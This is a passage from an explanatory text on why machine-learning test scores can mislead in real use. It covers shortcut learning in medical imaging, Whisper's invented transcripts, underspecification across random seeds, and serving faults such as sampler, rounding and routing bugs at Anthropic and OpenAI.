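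Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing at a diagnosis, so this part of the design helped to prevent confident false outputs. But an accuracy figure that covers only gradable photographs leaves out how many the system rejects. An earlier check of the algorithm used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, all of them gradable. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 90% of the rest, only 72% of all photographs get a correct result.

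After the study, Google began holding workshops with nurses and specialists to design a better process. A larger trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, with almost the same false alarm rate of about 4.5%. The trial excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes, so it provides less evidence about the most difficult cases.

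About 79% of the system's positive results were correct, but that share would be lower in a population where the disease is rarer. If only 1% of patients had the disease and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 17% of positive results would be correct.

Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings with Google's model through partners in India, Thailand and Australia. They give no error rates for those screenings, so the number is evidence of wide use but not of accuracy.

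### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, can write fluent sentences where a recording contains no speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they referred to violence or made up facts about people. Koenecke and colleagues found higher rates of invention in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

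Whisper generates text as a language model does, but it uses the audio as well as the text so far. During a pause, the audio gives little evidence of what comes next, so Whisper can output a likely continuation even if nobody said it. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), this way of generating text makes the problem worse.

The usual test of a speech recogniser cannot measure the fault on silent recordings. Developers report the word error rate,

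(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. For a recording without speech, N is zero and the rate is undefined. Suppose that 5% of the clips in use contain no speech and a recogniser writes text for 40% of them. Then 2% of all its transcripts are pure invention, but a test made up entirely of speech would contain none of these failures.

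In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on their own test set. The rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds and the length of the clips, so neither figure is a general failure rate for Whisper.

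Several partial remedies now exist. *Calm-Whisper* reports more than 80% fewer inventions on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it processed the audio, which reduced their 86.9% figure to 27.3% but made transcripts of real speech slightly worse. Barański and colleagues listed the phrases that Whisper most often invents so that software can remove them, but people also say some of those phrases, so the software could delete real speech.

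These remedies help users only if whoever runs the software adopts them, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes Whisper as the recogniser that people still use in practice. Developers also train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on the fault, though *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one of them, Distil-Whisper, produces less invented text than Whisper on long recordings. Recognisers from other companies have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for a model that its researchers had trained to detect uncertain audio.

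## Why models with equal test scores behave differently in use

An ordinary test checks whether a network's outputs are right, but not which features of the input produced them. Of two networks that diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, one may recognise the disease while the other recognises the hospital that made the X-ray. Both will score well if most of the pneumonia cases in the test come from one hospital, but they will behave differently at a new hospital.

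### How training finds shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They demonstrated one by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned position.

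The network learned this shortcut partly because its design gave every pixel position separate weights, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would not have learned it. Training by small steps also generally favours simple rules.

Cross-entropy loss adds to the problem. A small increase in the correct label's score lowers the loss in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. At the start, p is about 50%, so 1 − p is about 0.5. Once position alone has raised p to 99%, 1 − p is 0.01, and training pushes the network only about a fiftieth as hard to learn about shape. A network that relied entirely on position would label a star in a corner associated with moons "moon" with 99% confidence.

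### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a shortcut in 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without.

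A program could score an AUROC of about 0.86, not far below 0.931, without looking at the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If the program ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, it would rank the X-ray with pneumonia higher in about 73% of pairs that contain one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same collection and tie. Ties count half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

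Networks can easily learn which hospital system an image came from. One trained to identify the system was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The pneumonia network's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital system is of little use because all the images come from the same one.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied the pneumonia rates. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two systems. When one system had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the network's score on patients from those systems rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

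Despite the shortcut, the network trained on both hospital systems was still of some use. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, above the 0.725 and 0.756 of the networks trained on a single system. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these figures are rough, but the shortcut seems mainly to have inflated the test score.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They drew positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, taken from scientific papers and websites, and negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Their networks did well on held-out images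 from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, performance again dropped on the other dataset.

They then edited images to find out which features the networks were using. X-rays usually carry a small marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

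DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks lost just as much performance. So did networks tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which suggests that different labelling standards did not cause the drop.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning was a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

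### What a 95% average can hide

A network can also fail on one kind of patient without lowering its average score much. Suppose developers test a network on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare form of a disease, and then test an updated version on the same patients.

| | Rare form (50) | Everyone else (950) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25 right (50%) | 925 right (97.4%) | 95.0% |
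| New version | 15 right (30%) | 940 right (98.9%) | 95.5% |

The current version averages 95% accuracy but does no better than chance on the rare form. The new version looks like an improvement, but it does much worse on patients with that form. Developers who know about this group can measure accuracy on it separately, but with only 50 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way.

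In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worse on the patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

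A network can also do badly on a group of cases without relying on a shortcut like the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 in the test.

Medical foundation models can have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their features to detect small lung collapses. Most models did well when the image showed a chest tube, but none did better than random guessing when it didn't.

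### Underspecification

Shortcuts and hidden subgroups can affect every network trained on the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a further problem, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When a training procedure is underspecified, it can return many networks that score equally on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices determine which network a developer gets. One such choice is the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

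The hospital shortcut raised the test score, so a procedure that maximises the score should find it with any seed. Hidden subgroups are a measurement problem, because the average score combines groups that developers should score separately. With underspecification, a better network may exist with the same test score, so the test can't help developers find it. These problems can overlap, since the seed can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut or how well it does on a small group.

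Removing a shortcut that raises a network's test score will lower that score, but choosing the network that behaves best in use from several with equal scores doesn't have to.

### The same early epidemic, two different peaks

The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. If β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, the number of infected people changes at the rate

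dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For these two invented epidemics, the peak comes from the formula 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD):

| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
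| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Two versions of an epidemic model can fit the early data equally well, yet in a city of a million people, one predicts 300,000 infected at the peak and the other 45,000. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by computer, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, the length of time patients remain infectious. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside information, such as studies that estimate D.

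### What happened when only the seed changed

For image classification, the researchers trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, that differed only in their last stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

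| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies of ResNet-50 would be about half a point apart on the ordinary test and 11 points apart on pixelated pictures. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the distorted pictures.

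D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in medical images and tested them on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on this camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore have to interpret the same predicted probability differently depending on which network it had.

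The evidence was weaker for ten networks that classify skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one type.

The researchers also trained 15 networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three designs. They then changed the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and spread further apart. When two networks differed only in seed, these changes reversed their decisions for mostly different patients.

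For text, the team trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch, then trained each one further on specific tasks with 20 different seeds. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 networks matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The team then had each network compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman. The correlation between a network's ratings and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

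On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with the occupation figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

### Is the argument sound?

The paper's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

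1. A training procedure can return many networks with almost the same test score.
2. These networks behave differently under conditions that matter in use.
3. The small differences in their test scores don't show which will behave well.
4. A developer who chooses by test score alone therefore gets an arbitrary one of them, and needs further criteria to choose well.

The experiments strongly support the first premise. The third is compatible with *Accuracy on the Line*, which found that test accuracy predicts accuracy under many kinds of shift. That study compared networks with widely different scores, while the copies of ResNet-50 differed by tenths of a point. An ordinary test can help a developer choose between networks that score 60% and 80%, even if it can't separate two that score 75.9%. Some correlation remained among near ties, such as 0.47 between BiT's scores on ordinary pictures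 and on ObjectNet.

The second premise is more open to dispute, because the spread between copies is often small compared with the drop in accuracy they all share. Pixelating the pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the best and worst copies differed by about 11 points. On ObjectNet, the copies barely differed in accuracy. Most of these errors would therefore have occurred with any seed.

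D'Amour and colleagues reply that they mostly varied only the seed, while real developers also make many other arbitrary choices. Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual pictures. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. With disagreement like this in a medical model, a patient's diagnosis could depend on which copy the hospital bought.

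The spread also affects claims that one method is better than another. For *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected results from medical imaging studies that had trained the same network with several seeds. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. If two methods have standard deviations δ_A and δ_B between seeds, the standard error of the difference between them is

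SE = √(SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²)

A larger test reduces only SE_test. If both methods vary by 1 point, the standard error of their difference never falls below 1.4 points, so even an unlimited test can't establish a lead of less than about 2.3 points with 95% confidence. The original studies had at most 188 test cases each. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall spread to shrink on larger tests, though the spread within subgroups may remain substantial.

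Recent medical foundation models differ in how much their test scores vary between training seeds. *Nanopath* (2026) trained models of tissue images with two recipes, using three seeds for each, and the standard deviations of the overall scores were only 0.0023 and 0.0004. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports that two chest X-ray models varied by 0.001 or less in AUROC between seeds. A third, CheXWorld, varied by 0.014 and averaged 0.579 over three new seeds, compared with 0.616 for the original seed.

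Calibration can also depend on the seed. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), the calibration error of some medical vision-language models barely changed between seeds, but for one version of MedCLIP it had a standard deviation of 2.49 points. Developers therefore have to measure the spread for their own model, and an overall score may not show how much calibration varies between seeds on a small group or a new camera.

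### Averaging, more data and larger models

Averaging the outputs of several networks usually improves accuracy. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, it did so on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on the stress tests. On pixelated pictures, though, even the average of all 50 copies was no more accurate than the best single copy. A developer without labelled pixelated pictures could not have identified that copy, so averaging is still a sensible default.

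Averaging can also reduce confidence where networks disagree. If three detectors give an unfamiliar object a 95%, 60% and 10% chance of being a gun, the average is 55%. But averaging can't correct an error that all the networks share. For example, several pneumonia detectors trained on the pooled hospital data would probably all use the hospital as a clue.

More training data helps only if it breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Geirhos and colleagues found that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear just because a dataset gets bigger. In a study by Zech and colleagues, adding data from a second hospital created a shortcut because the two hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. Equalising the rates largely removed the shortcut's benefit. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four X-ray collections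 in which no network design was consistently robust. In that comparison, the datasets were judged more responsible than the designs.

Pretraining on broad data can help a model handle images from a new source. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared networks trained for a single task with adapted foundation models at outlining lesions in breast images. The single-task networks needed only a fraction of the available training images to match the foundation models on familiar data, but they did worse on images from a different source even when trained on the full set.

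Foundation models still learn shortcuts. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into features for diagnosis. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, for example through differences in how laboratories stain tissue. Mistakes about the type of cancer came from similarities to images of other types from the same centre.

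*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the medical centre could be predicted from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of those models. It also summarises a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who scored how far biological features outweighed signs of the centre. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Correcting both the image colours and the models' features did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

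### Choosing with stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing networks directly for the behaviour an application needs. A developer can score the network separately on each group of patients, test it under changed conditions such as a new camera, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues used the last method when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

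A developer can train several networks and keep the one that does best on the stress tests. This helps more when the networks' scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten networks will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For ResNet-50, that means a gain of 3.7 points on pixelated pictures but only 0.3 on ObjectNet.

Stress tests can also show developers what to change in training. After finding that the kidney networks relied on the time of day, the researchers trained a version without that information. In this preliminary experiment, the new version did as well as the originals on the ordinary test.

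Simple baselines offer another check. Geirhos and colleagues suggest testing whether a model that can't use the intended features still scores surprisingly well. Zech and colleagues did this by ranking X-rays only by hospital. *Nanopath* scored ten networks with random, untrained weights, which averaged 0.473, above chance but well below the trained models. The experiment could not show whether the untrained networks benefited from useful image statistics, shortcuts or weaknesses in the test.

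Knowing which stress tests to write is much harder. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another, so a few general tests can't replace the others. Hospital records may also lack the relevant detail. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups in which a network fails don't always match the information developers have about patients.

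Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but only those they think of. A radiologist can look for patterns in the errors. This revealed the chest-drain problem, but it might miss a rare group. Software can sort images into clusters by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, this produced one cluster with many errors, where 17% of the cases had drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, clustering did not separate the known groups well.

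*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a limit of this automatic search. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as those caused by scanner settings, so their internal features may not separate the images that these differences affect.

Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. A network that relied on positioning could therefore do well on both and still fail at a hospital that positions all its patients the same way.

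A stress test result also applies only to the network tested. If developers retrain the network, they need to repeat the stress tests, because a different random seed can change the result even when the data and design stay the same.

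## When the system served is not the system tested

Developers can change what users receive without changing any of a network's weights, because the answer also depends on the software around the network. If the input is a photograph, that software decodes the file, resizes the picture and rescales the pixel values before passing them to the network. If the input is a question to a chatbot, the serving system adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and stored parts of the conversation, and a router picks one of many servers to handle the request. That server's chips run compiled code that does the network's arithmetic at limited precision. A sampler then picks each word from the resulting probabilities.

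Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that users should think of a hosted model as a service, defined by its provider, limits and time of use as well as its weights. A test score describes that service only if the system served is the system tested (the fifth premise).

### Before the input reaches the network

The software that decodes an image file can affect a network's accuracy. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that common image libraries produce different pixel values from the same file, partly because some use a faster, less precise version of one decoding step. Accuracy fell when a network trained with one library ran with another. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), researchers ran one network on five phones, using the same stored photographs. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones agreed with one another,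 but the Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced a different set of results. The researchers thought the phones' JPEG decoding software was a more likely cause than their processors.

Plain mistakes do more damage. *ML-EXray* (2021) measured the effect on image classifiers of resizing pictures by the wrong method, swapping the colour channels, using the wrong range of pixel values and rotating the picture. If a network learned from pixels that run from −1 for black to 1 for white, but a phone app supplies values from 0 to 1, black arrives as 0, which the network learned as mid-grey. The network receives a washed-out picture, and the app shows no error message because 0 is a valid value.

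Engineers who build older kinds of machine-learning system, such as those that rank apps or search results, call this problem training-serving skew. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, defines it as a difference in performance between training and serving, and gives three causes. The data may change between training and serving, which is distribution shift. The model may influence its own future data, as when an app gets more clicks because the model put it first. The third cause, which is the one that matters here, is that the training and serving software may handle the same data differently.

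For example, a ranking system might look up a document's comment count in a table. If the table lists 2 comments during training and 200 when a user searches, the system makes a different prediction for the same document. Such faults can last a long time because the system keeps working. Google's app store once used a table that nobody had refreshed for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

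Zinkevich recommends using the same code in training and serving where possible, and saving the inputs the model receives in use so that developers can train on them. He also suggests checking that a single example gets exactly the same result in training and in serving. If it doesn't, there is probably an engineering error. By contrast, a model is expected to do somewhat worse on held-out data than on its training data, and worse again on the next day's data. Developers can compare the two results without knowing the correct output. The check is harder to use with language models, because their outputs can differ between two runs even when nothing is broken.

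### Rounding

Most language models run on 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap above 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds back to 1 again.

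A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them affects how the result is rounded. That order depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and how many requests the server is handling together, so the reply to one user can depend on how busy the service is. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model was run twice on the same question. At one point in the answer, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Because the software always picked the most likely word, the two answers diverged from there.

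The researchers ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The same model varied by only about one point on a test of 500 problems, so much of the larger figure comes from AIME'24 having so few problems.

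Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on six small models. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. For one model, 19% of maths word problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Another comparison of the same model's outputs, on a programming test, found identical text for only 26.2% of problems, but 97.6% of the programs had the same pass or fail result. Since rounding can correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones, the average score may hardly change. A developer can still report that average, but can't promise that the model will correctly answer in use every question it got right in the test.

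### Picking a word

The sampler's settings can matter more than rounding. Suppose a chatbot has written "The capital of Australia is", and the network gives the next word these probabilities: Canberra 90%, Sydney 6%, Melbourne 3.5% and Perth 0.5%. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a number T, as in temperature scaling. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged, and the sampler names the wrong city 10% of the time. At T = 0.5, this falls to 0.6%. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the most likely word, so it always names Canberra.

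If the developers test this model at temperature 0 and serve it at temperature 1, they will measure no errors on this question, but one in ten of the answers users see will be wrong. Each wrong answer will read as smoothly as the right one.

Samplers also cut off unlikely words to avoid nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, top-p sampling here keeps Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, which add up to 99.5%, and drops Perth.

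### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, users began to complain that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time.

The first fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation was likely to go there too. About 30%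 of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English might include the Thai word for "hello" or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

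The third fault had a longer history. Claude calculates next-token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converts some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could therefore compute different tokens as the most likely, and the program could drop the most likely token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

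But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler. To find the likeliest tokens quickly, the software used an approximate form of top-k, which was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the likeliest token. Here is what that does to the sentence about Australia, with a top-p threshold of 99%:

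| Next word | Network's probability | Working sampler | Likeliest word lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Sydney | 6% | 6.0% | 60% |
| Melbourne | 3.5% | 3.5% | 35% |
| Perth | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |

With Canberra removed, all the probability goes to the other three words, so every possible answer is false. The network gave Canberra a probability of 90%, yet the user reads that the capital is Sydney. Lowering the temperature makes Sydney more likely but cannot make the answer correct.

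Losing a word usually matters less than this. If "large" has a probability of 50% and "big" has 45%, losing "large" does no harm. Anthropic has not published examples of false statements that the fault caused, so the table shows what such a fault can do, not what users saw. The company confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact form of top-k, which is slightly slower.

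### Why the evaluations missed them

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tried the change on a small canary group. None of this revealed the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer may not detect a bad token along the way.

The faults also affected only part of the traffic. Suppose misrouting in the worst hour raised the error rate from 20% to 30% on the 16% of requests it affected. The overall error rate would rise by 1.6 points, less than the standard error of a 500-question test. When only 0.8% of requests were affected, as at first, the overall rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point. Even a large test can detect a routing fault only if its questions go through the same router as users' questions. Anthropic has since said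 that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like this one.

The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

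### Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, but none was in the chips or the compiler. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the models reason before answering, from high to medium, because long reasoning had sometimes made the program look frozen. The company's own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits, so its engineers expected this loss. Most users kept the medium setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to see that the setting could be changed. But the engineers had misjudged what users would prefer, and they restored the old default on 7 April.

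On 26 March, engineers changed how Claude Code handles stored context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can take account of why it made each edit. To save money, the engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a programming error, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The conversation still contained the model's edits but not the reasons for them, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

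That error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When they later had their own models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, with enough of the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the error.

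The third change added a sentence or two to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests missed the drop because they didn't include the kind of work that the limit made worse.

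OpenAI has had the same problem as Anthropic. In September 2026, the head of its programming tool, Codex, said the team had found and fixed several defects after complaints about the quality of GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

### Worse answers and false ones

A serving fault can make answers worse without making them false. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may repeat a search, which wastes the user's time but doesn't mislead them. A claim from the same model that a broken program works would be a confident false output. Anthropic's two accounts describe lower quality in general and don't count false statements, so we can't tell from them how many confident errors the incidents added.

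The most obvious faults may be among the least deceptive. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. The technology site Gizmodo described replies that mixed English, Spanish and gibberish, and others that repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. OpenAI said that a change meant to improve the service had introduced a bug. A language model handles each token as a number, and on certain GPU configurations the low-level code that runs the model gave incorrect results, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error can produce a word that doesn't fit the sentence.

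Those replies were unlikely to fool anyone, and people were posting them online within hours. A Thai greeting in an English paragraph is also easy to spot. But the output shows no such sign of a fault when a sampler turns Canberra into Sydney, or when an image decoder shifts a medical network's probability from just above a threshold to just below it.

### The same weights on other companies' servers

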